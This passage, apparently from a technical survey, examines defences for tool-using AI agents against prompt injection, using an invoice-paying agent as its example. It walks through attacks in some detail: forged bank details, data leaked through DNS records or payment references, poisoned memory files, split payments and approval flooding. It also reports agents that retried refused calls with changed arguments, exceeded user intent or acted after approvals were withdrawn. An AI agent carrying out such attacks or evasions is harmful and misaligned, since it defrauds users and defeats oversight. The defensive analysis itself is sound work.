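In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, an agent tries to release new software. The testing service must confirm that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, the review service must confirm that two people approved the change, and the security scanner must confirm that it found no serious flaws. The agent cannot forge these confirmations because it doesn't have the services' signing keys, and it cannot reuse last week's because they carry a different identifier.

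For a payment, the gate could check the account against the supplier database and the amount against an order in the purchasing system. The order check would block the payment if an email had changed the amount from $48 to $480, a change that neither the supplier's record nor the $500 limit can be relied on to catch. It works only for purchases that somebody has already entered in the purchasing system.

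The hub can verify that a service signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. A fact can also change between the confirmation and the action, so confirmations have to expire quickly. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the pattern does not stop an agent from requesting a permitted action for the wrong reason, or from splitting a harmful goal into permitted steps. The design is a proof of concept without test results, and the extra requests make it too slow and costly for routine actions.

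### Fixed rules

The hub's policy is a set of fixed rules, the simplest kind of decider. Uchibeke's version gives each agent a signed "passport" that lists its capabilities and limits, such as the largest permitted payment and the permitted recipients. Before a tool call runs, ordinary code checks that the passport is active and includes the required capability, that a policy for that capability exists, and that the call's arguments break none of the policy's rules. If the policy is missing or the service is down, the gate refuses the call. The rules are comparisons and membership tests, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer. The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the server.

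Uchibeke's company tested the gate in a public contest, with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts at the hardest level. However, the agent at the hardest level had no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so the gate would have refused any transfer. The contest shows that conversation could not override the rules, but it does not test rules loose enough for real work. The participants also spoke to the agent directly instead of planting text for it to read.

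Progent, which Qu and colleagues assessed, also applies rules to each tool and its arguments. Sequeira and Iqbal replayed recorded agent runs through it and found a weakness that applies to any list of permitted values. In some of their office tasks, the user wants to email a colleague named Lily. In others, the user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, and an attacker injects an instruction to send Lily an email the attacker wrote. The rules must allow Lily's address for the legitimate emails to go through, but then the attack succeeds too.

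A fixed rule works better when the right value does not depend on the task. For example, a supplier's account is the same whatever the employee asks for, so the company can check it against one record. A fixed rule works less well for message recipients, because the people an employee wants to contact change with every request.

### Permissions derived from the request

Few users would write new rules for every request. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) have a model or a rule-based program derive them. These rules form an *intent certificate*, a short-lived record of the actions, resources and amounts that the request justifies. The certificate is based only on the user's own message, so text in an attachment cannot add a permission. The gate hides tools that the certificate does not cover and checks each proposed call against the certificate's limits.

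For example, if a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the agent would see the reading tools but not the bulk export tool, even if its account normally allows exports. The certificate can only narrow the company's existing rules, so a mistake in it never gives the agent more access than those rules allow. The certificate may still allow more than the user asked for, and this happened often in the tests.

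Zhu and Wang ran three open-weight models on 34 synthetic tasks, three times each. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system carried out no unsafe action but accepted 40 unsafe drafts for later review. In 108 trials with legitimate requests, it completed none without review and produced 36 acceptable drafts. Most of the other legitimate-request trials failed because the model wrote a malformed call.

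The absence of completed unsafe actions is therefore weak evidence that the certificates work. The underlying system already turned risky actions into drafts, and in a separate test on 176 scripted tasks it carried out no unsafe actions even without certificates. In that test, the certificates hid tools and rejected calls that the request did not justify.

The models' main weakness was setting detailed limits. In a separate test, they identified the right kind of action for 73% to 85% of requests but the right limits on resources for only 18% to 58%. Of the 40 unsafe drafts, 24 came from certificates with missing or weak limits on the amount. Zhu and Wang applied stricter checks to the recorded trials, which eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts but also reduced the acceptable drafts from 36 to 15.

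The employee's request contains one precise limit, $500. "Supplier" is much vaguer, and the request doesn't identify an account. A derived permission could hide the tools the invoice task doesn't need, but the company would still have to provide the rule for accounts.

### Where the values came from

A gate can also set a separate requirement for the origin of each argument, as the label policy for `pay` did. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same principle, that trusted sources must authorise the operation and its target, while outside content may supply other values, such as the amount on an invoice.

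Instead of programming this rule, Yan and colleagues train a small network on the outcomes of past decisions. The network compares the proposed action with an alternative, such as refusing a payment or sending it to the account the user named. The comparison matters because a refusal leaves the invoice unpaid. On one benchmark of unsafe tool calls, the method improved on the best earlier defence by about 7 points of F1, a score that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. For prompt injection, it chose between two complete runs that had already taken place in a copy of the test environment. A company could do the same with payments only if it had a realistic simulation of its bank.

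AGATE uses explicit checks. One tests whether the agent has authority for the call. That authority can come from the operator's settings or from an approval that the harness recorded. A document cannot create an approval by claiming that one exists. Another check compares the outgoing arguments with fragments of text that the agent has read, to catch data being sent where it should not go.

In one test scenario, a user asks an agent to process two refunds if a standing authorisation exists. An attacker has written in the agent's memory file that the user approved such refunds indefinitely. AGATE refused the call when the operator had not declared the refund tool as permitted. If the operator had given general permission to use the tool, the call would have passed the authority check, and only the text comparison could have stopped the refund.

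That comparison can lead AGATE to refuse harmless calls and allow harmful ones. AGATE refused at least one call in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. Zhang and colleagues attribute five of the eight refusals to legitimate reuse of text and two to file names that happened to match. In another scenario, AGATE refused a call to a simulated tool that would permanently delete emails, but the agent rewrote the arguments and the new call went through. Zhang and colleagues report how many calls AGATE refused, but not how many attacks it prevented.

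Agent-Sentry learns which origins are normal. It has the agent's model report where each argument came from and checks these reports against the recorded text, since the model may be wrong or influenced by an attacker. A classifier then uses the order of the calls and the origins of their arguments to label each call as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. If a call is ambiguous, the gate looks for its values in a list from earlier legitimate runs and sends any unresolved cases to a language model. With Lily's address, the classifier finds a recipient from an untrusted source, and the language model then detects that the user never asked to email anyone.

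The table compares Agent-Sentry with Progent and CaMeL in tests by Sequeira and Iqbal. "Allowed" is the percentage of legitimate runs that passed without interruption, and "blocked" is the percentage of successful attacks that the defence would have stopped. Their own benchmark has 5,380 recorded runs, and the set from AgentDojo and AgentDyn has 670.

| Defence | Own benchmark: allowed | Own benchmark: blocked | AgentDojo and AgentDyn: allowed | AgentDojo and AgentDyn: blocked |
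|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier | 96.4 | 96.8 | 69.1 | 91.2 |
| Agent-Sentry, rule-based classifier | 89.3 | 95.3 | 87.1 | 93.2 |
| Agent-Sentry, rules fitted to the test runs | 99.8 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 94.3 |
| Progent | 69.2 | 97.7 | 93.7 | 88.4 |
| CaMeL | – | – | 31.0 | 99.3 |

The 95.1% and 94.3% in the paper's abstract come from rules tested on the same runs they were fitted to. Sequeira and Iqbal argue that this is fair because Progent's rules also draw on full knowledge of the environment. The 87.1% and 93.2% above are better estimates of how the gate handles new tasks, though even these assume similar tasks. When the trained classifier learned only from the researchers' own benchmark, it allowed 64.4% of the legitimate AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs.

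Progent's 93.7% measures something different from the AgentDyn results, in which agents using Progent completed at most a quarter of the tasks. Sequeira and Iqbal got the 93.7% by replaying runs that had already succeeded and counting how many Progent would have allowed. For AgentDyn, Li, Wen and colleagues had agents attempt each task from the beginning with Progent in place.

Agent-Sentry's rule-based classifier also lets the gate allow any call that matches none of its known patterns. This default conflicts with zero trust, where a designer would want the gate to refuse an unfamiliar call or examine it more closely.

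### A second model

Rules and classifiers cannot easily determine whether an action serves the user's purpose, so some designs use another language model for this check. That model needs enough information to judge the action, but any outside text it reads could manipulate it, just as it could the agent.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the *User Alignment Critic*, a second model that checks each action proposed by Google Chrome's browsing agent against the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a page cannot reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the planning model gets feedback and can try again. After repeated failures, the browser returns control to the user.

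A critic of this kind would probably stop the invoice agent from forwarding the inbox to a stranger, because the employee asked for nothing like it. The forged payment is harder to detect, because a proposed payment of $480 is consistent with a request to pay invoices. The only sign of trouble is that the account differs from the one in the supplier's record, so the critic would need that record to detect the forgery.

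Agent-Sentry's judge also receives short excerpts of the untrusted text behind each argument, enclosed in markers, with an instruction to treat them as data. This lets it detect a sentence such as "use this account instead" at the end of an invoice. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that it may not catch a realistic fake invoice that contains the attacker's account number.

The judge's accuracy also depends heavily on how its prompt is worded. Used alone on the researchers' benchmark with a carefully tuned prompt, the judge allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks. With a basic prompt, the same model allowed 82.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks. Agent-Sentry therefore consults the judge only for ambiguous calls, which made up 3.1% of decisions in the version with the trained classifier.

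Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports error rates for a similar design in a commercial coding agent. The checking model sees the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the results of tool calls. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Those cases involved an overeager agent rather than prompt injection, and 52 is a small sample, but a 17% miss rate is too high for payments without another safeguard.

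### Asking a person

A person can answer questions that no record settles, such as whether the company really ordered something. But people tire of approving requests. The same Anthropic publication reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. The refusal rate for dangerous requests is more informative, and in Anthropic's August 2026 study few testers refused them.

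Some people respond to frequent approval prompts by turning them off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. This may reflect growing confidence as well as fatigue. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that some now watch the whole run instead of approving each step. Watching works when the user can undo a mistake, as with a code edit, but it doesn't work for a bank transfer, which the user may be unable to reverse.

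An attacker can also deliberately wear reviewers out by producing plausible drafts. Zhu and Wang include this attack in their threat model but did not measure its effect. Their main test would have given a reviewer 40 unsafe drafts and 36 acceptable ones. Unsafe drafts would be far rarer in ordinary use, so reviewers would probably be less alert to them.

An approval should cover only the call the person saw. AGATE ties each approval to the session and to a digest of the exact arguments, so changing the recipient requires a new approval. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and can be used three times. That may suit a harmless command, but one approval should never cover more than one payment.

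### The cost of false blocks

A gate that is wrong only occasionally can still make an agent unreliable, because a long task gives it many chances to be wrong. If the gate wrongly blocks each legitimate action with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, a task with *n* actions passes without a false block with probability

*P* = (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

At a false-block rate of 2%, the probability *P* that none of 30 actions is falsely blocked is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The table gives *P* for a short task, such as five payments and a summary, and for a longer one.

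| False-block rate | 6 actions | 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 98% | 89% |
| 2% | 89% | 55% |
| 10% | 53% | 4% |

A gate that wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate actions is realistic. Agent-Sentry's trained classifier blocked 3.6% of legitimate runs on the researchers' own benchmark, where runs averaged about two actions, so the rate was roughly 1.8% per action. At that rate, about 58% of legitimate 30-action tasks would get through. For 95% to get through, the rate would have to be below 0.17% per action.

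In practice, errors are correlated. A rule that mishandles one supplier's invoices will block that supplier every month, which is annoying but makes the error easy to find and fix. When a model judges each action from scratch, its errors are more scattered and harder to correct.

A task can continue after an action is blocked, because the agent may find another way or a person may approve the call. Uchibeke's gate returns the reason for each refusal so that the agent can explain it to the user. That reason could also help a hijacked agent find a call that passes, and AGATE's email-deletion case shows that an agent may try again with different arguments. A gate should therefore limit the number of attempts and treat a modified retry of a refused call as a reason to involve a person.

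The simplest way to reduce false blocks is to run the error-prone checks less often. Fixed rules can settle most of the invoice agent's actions, including its one email, which may go only to the employee. Slower or less certain checks can then run only on the few calls that the rules don't settle.

### Permitted actions that add up to a leak

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which every step looks routine. An agent reads a maintenance guide with instructions to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a DNS record. The agent is allowed to read files and update DNS records. But the value is really a server's password, and anyone who controls the domain can now read it. A gate that examines only the update receives a permitted tool call containing a short string of characters.

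In NIST's zero trust standard, Rose and colleagues call a decision method *singular* if it judges each request by itself and *contextual* if it also considers the requester's recent history. A singular method is faster but can miss an attack that stays within the requester's normal permissions. In their example of a contextual method, the system raises an alert if a human resources employee who usually opens 20 to 30 records a day suddenly requests more than 100.

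Uchibeke's gate is singular, meaning that it checks each action on its own. Uchibeke acknowledges that someone could split a large transfer into small ones that each pass, and a draft of the next version adds running totals. Agent-Sentry is contextual within one run, because its classifier uses the earlier calls. AGATE records the text the agent has read, the approvals it has used up and the actions it has already requested.

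AGATE could catch the DNS leak because it keeps a record of what the agent has read. If that record includes the file's contents and the domain is not on the trusted list, AGATE can detect the value in the outgoing call. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this attack without AGATE, using a harmless stand-in for the password, and the agents put the value in the DNS request on both platforms they tried. They explain how AGATE would detect it but do not report a test in which it did. AGATE compares fragments of 12 characters, so an attacker might avoid a match by having the agent send the secret in shorter pieces.

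AGATE's *effect ledger* detects repeated requests instead. It gives each request a key based on what the request acts on: the file path for a write, the site and path for a web request, and the tool and its target for most other calls. If a request that crosses a protected boundary has the same key as an earlier one, the gate requires fresh approval, even if the contents differ and an existing permission would cover it. When nobody is available to approve the request, the gate refuses it and keeps it for review. Twenty web requests that each carry one piece of a secret to the same address would therefore trigger this check at the second request.

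An attacker can get around the ledger by changing the key. For example, web requests to `/a`, `/b` and `/c` on the same site count as three different targets. The ledger also keeps only about 128 recent keys per session, so a slow leak over several sessions could escape it. It can also stop legitimate repeats, such as two invoices from one supplier. Because it records requests that the gate has reviewed, not actions that succeeded, a payment that failed because of a network error would need approval again when retried.

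Memory writes create another kind of combination, in which a write in one session can cause harm in a later one. AGATE saves a proposed change to a protected memory file as a draft and waits for the operator to accept it. This covers the ordinary tools for writing and editing files, but an agent can bypass it by changing the same file with a shell command, so the operating system also needs to protect memory.

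### A rule for `pay`

The rule below combines fixed limits with the amount's origin and the payment history. `ASK` sends the payment to a person. The sender's domain comes from the trust label that the harness attached to the amount. The company sets the ceiling for the whole task.

```python
def check_pay(call, task, records, history):
    if task.expired or "pay" not in task.tools:
        return DENY                       # not part of this task
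    if not 0 < call.amount < 500:
        return DENY                       # the employee's limit
    supplier = records.owner_of(call.account)
    if supplier is None:
        return DENY                       # account not on record
    if label(call.amount).sender_domain != supplier.domain:
        return ASK                        # invoice came from elsewhere
    if call.account in history.paid_this_month:
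        return ASK                        # duplicate or split payment?
    if history.task_total + call.amount > task.ceiling:
        return ASK                        # too much in total
    return ALLOW
```

The forged invoice fails the third test because the attacker's account is not in the company's records. A new supplier's first invoice also fails, but the agent can list it as unpaid in the summary so that someone in finance can confirm the account and add it to the records. Returning `ASK` when this test fails would be riskier, because a tired employee might approve the attacker's account.

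The fourth test connects the invoice to the supplier who receives the money. Without it, anyone could send a fake bill in a genuine supplier's name and cause an unwanted payment to that supplier. Some suppliers send invoices through a billing service with a different domain. The company can add that domain to those suppliers' records, but other customers of the same service would then also pass the test.

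The last two tests need a history of past payments to catch the ten payments of $480 that would each pass the $500 limit. That history has to include earlier sessions, or an attacker could spread the payments across several. The gate must also check the history and record the new payment in a single step. Otherwise, two calls arriving at the same moment could both pass before either is recorded.

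An attacker who controls a real supplier's mailbox can still turn a $48 bill into a $480 one, because the sender, the account and the amount all pass the checks. Stopping this requires checking the price against an independent record, such as the purchase order in the courier example.

The rule also works only if the agent cannot change the records the rule relies on. If the agent had another tool that edits supplier details, a planted email could make it replace the account number and then pay, and the payment would pass every test. Editing a supplier's account therefore needs a gate at least as strict as the one on `pay`.

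## How do labels, plan review and gates work together on one task?

CaMeL already combines a fixed plan with labelled values, and the rule for `pay` checks a trust label. To see what each control adds on the invoice task, suppose the company has made two mistakes. First, the planner wrote `account=invoice.account`, which takes the account number from the email, and the employee approved the plan without noticing. Second, the plan has a quarantined model read all of this month's mail and then write the payment reference, a short text passed to `pay` that the recipient sees on its bank statement.

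The labels and the gate work as described earlier, with the added rule that a payment's recipient must be permitted to read everything that went into the payment reference.

### Four attacks on the invoice task

The simplest attack is an email telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. All three controls stop it. The plan has no forwarding step, and its only email goes to the employee. Even without a plan, the gate would block an email to anyone other than the employee. The confidentiality labels would also block the message, because the attacker is not permitted to read other people's mail.

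The employee approved the plan before the harness opened any email, and the same program runs whether the invoice's bank details are genuine or altered. The label can stop a payment to an altered account because the account number came from an email and the policy requires one from a trusted source. The gate can stop it because the account doesn't belong to any supplier in the register.

The company needs both checks. The label rule would block legitimate invoices too if the register did not endorse matching numbers. The gate also needs the sender's domain from the label, because otherwise it would accept an account that belongs to a different genuine supplier.

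A dishonest supplier could instead steal data a little at a time. It sends five real invoices for $20 each. Hidden text in each invoice tells the agent to put a piece of a confidential email in the payment reference. If a reference holds 18 characters, five payments can carry 90, enough for a password. Each payment is small and goes to an account on record. The gate returns `ASK` at the second payment to the same account, but by then the agent has sent the first piece, and the reviewer may see only a harmless-looking code.

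The label stops the first payment. The model that wrote the reference had read everybody's mail, so only someone allowed to read all of that mail may see the reference. Splitting the text into shorter pieces might get it past AGATE's text comparison, but it doesn't change the label, which depends on what the model read. The rule would also block honest payments until the company has the model write each reference from that supplier's invoice alone.

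An attacker may also just want to mislead the employee. The supplier names in the summary come from the emails, so an attacker could supply the name "Northgate Ltd, account overdue, call the number below". The plan includes the summary, and the gate permits emailing it to the employee. The label marks the text as untrusted but cannot show that it is false.

| Attack | Plan review | Labels | Gate |
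|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the mailbox | Stops it: the plan has no such step | Stop it: the attacker may not read the mail | Stops it: only the employee may receive email |
| Altered bank details | Misses it: the plan is the same for an honest invoice | Stop it: the account number came from an email | Stops it: the account is not in the register |
| Small leaks in payment references | Misses it, unless a reviewer checks what the references are made from | Stop the first payment: the supplier may not read the source | Lets the first payment through and sends the second to a person |
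| Distorted summary | Misses it: the task includes a summary | Mark the text as untrusted but let it through | Misses it: the email is permitted |

Qu and colleagues explain that the last attack is the hardest to stop because a model has to read untrusted text to summarise it, whereas software can keep a tool call and its arguments separate from that text. The company can reduce the problem by taking names from the supplier register and amounts from the gate's log of completed payments. It can also list the sender of every email the program skipped, in case planted text made the quarantined model classify a real bill as junk. Planted text could still affect a summary of what suppliers wrote.

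### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program before a violation. Firewalls work this way, and so does a per-action gate. Let *p*(σ) mean that a single run σ is acceptable. A policy then has to meet three conditions:

- Each run passes or fails by itself. The system satisfies the policy exactly when *p*(σ) holds for every run σ that the system can produce.
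- No later step can repair a violation. If *p*(τ) is false for a partial run τ, then *p*(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
- Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If *p*(σ) is false, it is already false for some finite beginning of σ.

Policies of this kind are called *safety properties*, and they require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it halts the program if a send occurs in the second state. So a gate can use history if it records the relevant steps.

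Information flow fails the first condition. Suppose the company sets a $2,000 ceiling for the whole task, and a supplier's payment waits because it would exceed that amount. The supplier may learn from the delay that other suppliers billed a lot this month. Nobody can establish this from that run alone, without comparing it with runs in which the other invoices were different. Security theorists now call an information-flow policy a *hyperproperty*, meaning a condition on the whole set of possible runs.

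Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy that rules out some harmless runs as well as the leaks. Labels do the same, so over-labelling is hard to avoid.

Plan review falls outside Schneider's class of monitors because a checker that reads the program can examine branches that a given run never takes. It could find that the ceiling makes one supplier's payment depend on the others' bills. But it runs before the data exist, so it can't check whether an account number is right. A gate has the number but checks only one action at a time, and a label carries the number's history from the email to the gate.

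A gate also cannot make anything happen, so it cannot guarantee that every valid invoice is eventually paid. That guarantee is not a safety property, because any unfinished run might still end in payment. A rule that no valid invoice waits more than ten days is a safety property, but a gate cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The invoice gate can prevent a payment, but it can only observe the arrival of an email or the end of an approval period.

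### What an approval covers

When the gate returns `ASK`, an attacker can target the approval too. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) require that an attacker who controls the agent be unable to produce the approval, and that the approval commit to exactly the action that runs. European payment rules already require something similar for remote payments. The payer's authentication code must depend on the amount and the payee, and changing either must invalidate it.

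Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, ASU, that works as follows:

1. The gateway converts the proposed call, with all its arguments, to a standard form and computes a *digest*, a short fingerprint that changes if any argument changes.
2. It builds the approval screen from that form and shows it on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
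3. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that includes the digest, an identifier for this approval and a random number used only once.
4. The gateway runs the call it stored, once, before the approval expires. If the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, the digests don't match and nothing runs.

What the approval screen shows matters as much as the signature. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models as approvers. In one test, a hijacked agent tried to email a report to the user's boss with a hidden copy to an outsider, and its description of the email left out the copy. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the gateway's screen. Across 23 attacks, the gateway's screen raised the refusal rate from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on that screen, mostly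 because the test messages contained placeholder text. No people took part, so the test does not show how carefully an employee would read the screen.

Many agent toolkits bind approvals more loosely. Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one partly passed, and the other four allowed the arguments to change after approval. LangGraph and Agno, for example, run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the task resumes. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) avoids this by saving the complete call and resuming from that copy.

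Approving a plan is a separate decision from approving a payment. Devin, a commercial coding agent, has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. For invoices, approving the plan should cover the order of the steps and the source of each value, but not an account number that nobody has seen yet.

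### What voids an approval

A saved call keeps its arguments, but the facts behind the approval can still change. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, lists five conditions that must hold at the moment an action takes effect. Here they are applied to a payment:

| Condition | What would void the approval |
|---|---|
| The approval is still live | The employee withdraws it, or it expires |
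| The facts it relied on are current | Finance changes the supplier's account in the register |
| Required earlier steps are complete | A second approver has not confirmed |
| The action matches the approval | The amount, account or reference is different |
| This run may still act | The employee has cancelled the task |

He collected 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the approval never covered the action that ran. In the other five, an approval remained in effect after a change such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy.

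All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the employee approves a payment when the supplier's record is at version 7. Finance then changes the account, creating version 8. A manager approves the payment for version 8 but later withdraws that approval. A gate that checks separately for a live approval and for one that names the current version will find both, although no live approval covers the new account.

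As with the payment history, the gate must check these conditions and make the payment in one indivisible step. If the approval and payment services are separate, Santos-Grueiro's design has the approval service issue a single-use reservation for the exact action, and the payment service uses it up as it pays. The reservation can stay valid briefly after the approval is withdrawn. If it lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of a common time, the payment can happen up to τ + 2ε seconds after the reservation was issued. With a 60-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, the maximum delay is 62 seconds.

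An agent can't be relied on to notice such changes. In 36 test runs per model, the owner withdrew an approval during the task or changed a fact it depended on. The prompt told the agents to act only while their approval and its conditions held. Without a signal, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an unauthorised change in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. A direct notice reduced these counts to 1 and 0. A tool for checking the status reduced them to 2 and 22. Sonnet's count stayed high mainly because it seldom used the tool. The harness should therefore send notices, but the gate should still check the conditions.

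### Which control wins

Schneider shows that monitors used together enforce the conjunction of their policies, so an action runs only if every monitor allows it. In the invoice task, `DENY` from any control therefore overrides `ASK`, and `ASK` overrides `ALLOW`. When approval policies overlap, *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) instead applies the one with the highest priority. That makes the outcome predictable, but a permissive policy with a high priority could override a stricter one.

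If the employee approved the plan but the gate refuses a payment, the refusal should stand, because the gate has the account number, which the employee didn't have when approving the plan. If the gate would allow an action that is not in the plan, the harness should still refuse it until the agent has a new approved plan.

A person's approval endorses an untrusted account number only if that person checked it against an independent source.

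An approval shouldn't remove a spending limit either. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, requires a call to pass two separate checks, the contract's quota and a reviewer's consent to that exact call. If the tool fails, the agent still loses the approval and the unit of quota. This can be annoying after a network error, but it's safer for payments, since the first attempt may have gone through without the agent receiving confirmation.

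Combining checks also combines their mistakes, including refusals of legitimate actions. A system can enforce a safety policy and still make such refusals because, as Schneider observes, a policy that permits nothing enforces every safety policy. If the label check and the gate each wrongly refuse 2% of legitimate actions, and their errors are independent, a six-action task avoids false refusals about 78% of the time, compared with 89% for the gate alone.

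### Stop, ask or roll back

Stopping is the right response when a reliable record settles the matter, for example when an account is missing from the register. Asking makes sense if a person knows something that isn't in the records. *ClawGuard* (2026) puts ambiguous calls in a queue for the user and blocks them if the user refuses or doesn't answer in time. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent can continue with other work while it waits. That suits the invoice task because one doubtful bill doesn't have to delay the rest, but the gate has to recheck the facts when the answer arrives.

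The queue of pending approvals needs a limit. In five of the toolkits that Kodathala and colleagues examined, one model turn could create 20 pending approvals, and none of the seven mechanisms they could test for flooding limited the number. ASU allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Even with these limits, flooding succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials against a simulated human approver.

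A refusal works better when the agent has a permitted alternative. Santos-Grueiro gave coding agents a task that ended in publishing a fix, then silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system. Three of his five models reliably produced working fixes. In 11 of their 12 runs, the agent met a refusal and published to a test system instead. The instructions named that system as a fallback, and it had its own approval. The invoice agent already has such a fallback, since it can list the bill as unpaid.

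Rolling back works for drafts and memory entries but seldom for a bank transfer. It can also make a used approval valid again, and in five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues audited, the same action ran twice as a result. The list of used approvals therefore has to be stored outside the state that a rollback restores.

### Recovering from a bad label

Suppose the company discovers on the 20th that someone has controlled a supplier's mailbox since the 1st. The label "sender's domain verified" was accurate, but the company can no longer rely on it as evidence that the supplier sent the invoices. A similar problem arises if a developer has marked a tool's output as trusted by mistake. If the harness recorded which inputs produced each value, the company can work forward from the bad source:

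1. Lower the source's label and pause any actions that depend on it.
2. Follow the records to every value computed from the source and recalculate its label.
3. Void unused approvals that relied on those values.
4. Delete affected drafts and memory entries, contact the bank about payments already made and send the employee a corrected summary.
5. Repeat the affected steps from the last clean state, with new approvals.

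The record has to show what influenced the agent's actions as well as the evidence for its claims. Wang and colleagues point out that different runs can produce the same links between claims and supporting sources, so those links alone cannot show how an agent reached an action. They also found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of records, and few reports of logs that reveal tampering. Without such a log, an attacker who can edit the records could hide the payments that most need attention.

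Because the invoice program handles each email separately, the damage is mostly confined to one supplier's payments and the shared summary. With an ordinary agent loop, the company might have to redo the whole session.

### Brauchler's design

Brauchler, in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, presented a practical combination of these ideas at the Black Hat USA security conference in 2025. He works at the security firm NCC Group and starts from the rule that a model deserves only as much trust as its least trusted input. His design has four main parts:

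- *Trust binding* attaches the user's own permissions to each tool call in the application's backend, where the model can't change them.
- *Trust tagging* labels the application's data and reduces the available tools when the model reads something less trusted.
- *Trust splitting* divides the work between a low-privilege and a high-privilege model, as in the Dual LLM pattern.
- *Input/output synchronisation* makes the approval screen match the real action. Brauchler's counterexample shows a user approving a friend request when the actual call is `transfer_funds`.

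In his example, a user wants a raincoat. A low-privilege model reads the product reviews and recommends `<Coat:33>`. The privileged model, which can make purchases, receives this identifier but not the reviews. When the user asks to buy the coat, the application asks the user to confirm that exact item. NCC Group likewise recommends placeholders, which hide untrusted output much as the variables in FIDES do.

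A fake review cannot add a purchase here, but it can influence which coat the model recommends. The buyer should therefore see the product's name, price and seller, because an identifier means little to a person. Trust binding would not stop a forged invoice either if the employee is allowed to pay any account. The slides describe the design but include no measurements of how well it works.

Brauchler also suggests that designers imagine replacing every model that reads untrusted data with an attacker and consider what the attacker could do. In the original invoice program, the attacker could name any registered supplier, choose any amount below $500 or hide a real invoice. The gate's sender check would catch most payments to the wrong supplier and refer them to a person, but it wouldn't find the hidden invoice.

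### A cheap and a strict configuration

Few tasks justify every control. The table compares a minimal configuration for an agent that only summarises supplier emails with a strict one for an agent that pays the invoices.

| Decision | Cheap: summarise emails | Strict: pay invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | One per tool, with all email untrusted | One per field, with its source and permitted readers |
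| Plan | None | A fixed program, with a software check on the source of every account and recipient |
| Gate | After reading mail, the agent may only answer the employee | Checks on the register, sender, amount, reference and payment history |
| Approval | None | One exact payment, used once, with a short expiry |
| If a check is unavailable | Deliver the summary with a warning | Leave the invoice unpaid and report it |
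| After a bad label | Discard the summary and write a new one | Trace affected values and contact the bank |

The low-compute gate is nearly the same as Schneider's rule against sending after reading, except that it allows answers to the employee. Those answers must not automatically load outside images or links, or an attacker could still extract data the way EchoLeak did.

The strict configuration adds little computing time. ASU returned a request for approval in about 3.5 milliseconds, excluding network delays and the time a person needs to decide. The greater burden is writing the policies, keeping the register accurate and handling the invoices that the controls reject.

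In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, approval on a separate phone stopped no more attacks than approval on a trusted screen on the agent's own computer, but the attacker never controlled that screen in those tests. The phone is more useful if the agent can run code on the employee's machine.

An "allow similar" option saves time but is risky for payments. In simulations, an attacker tried to extend an approval to a new recipient. The option reduced successful attacks from 20% to zero with a fairly attentive approver, but raised them from 30% to 70% with a careless one, whose single mistaken approval also covered later actions.

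With the lighter configuration, the main danger is a distorted summary. That may be acceptable if the employee only wants to know which suppliers have written. But if the employee copies account numbers from the summary into the bank's website, a false summary can cause the same loss as a forged call to `pay`, so the task needs the strict checks on those numbers.

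## How well do these defences hold against attackers who adapt?

FIDES and CaMeL were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with ready-made attacks. A real attacker can send a message, see whether it works and write a better one. A defence may therefore do well on the benchmark because it detects familiar messages, but fail against new ones.

### How AgentDojo measures success

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines simulated applications with two kinds of task. A *user task* is an ordinary request, such as paying the bill in a file. An *injection task* is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing each user task with every injection task in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

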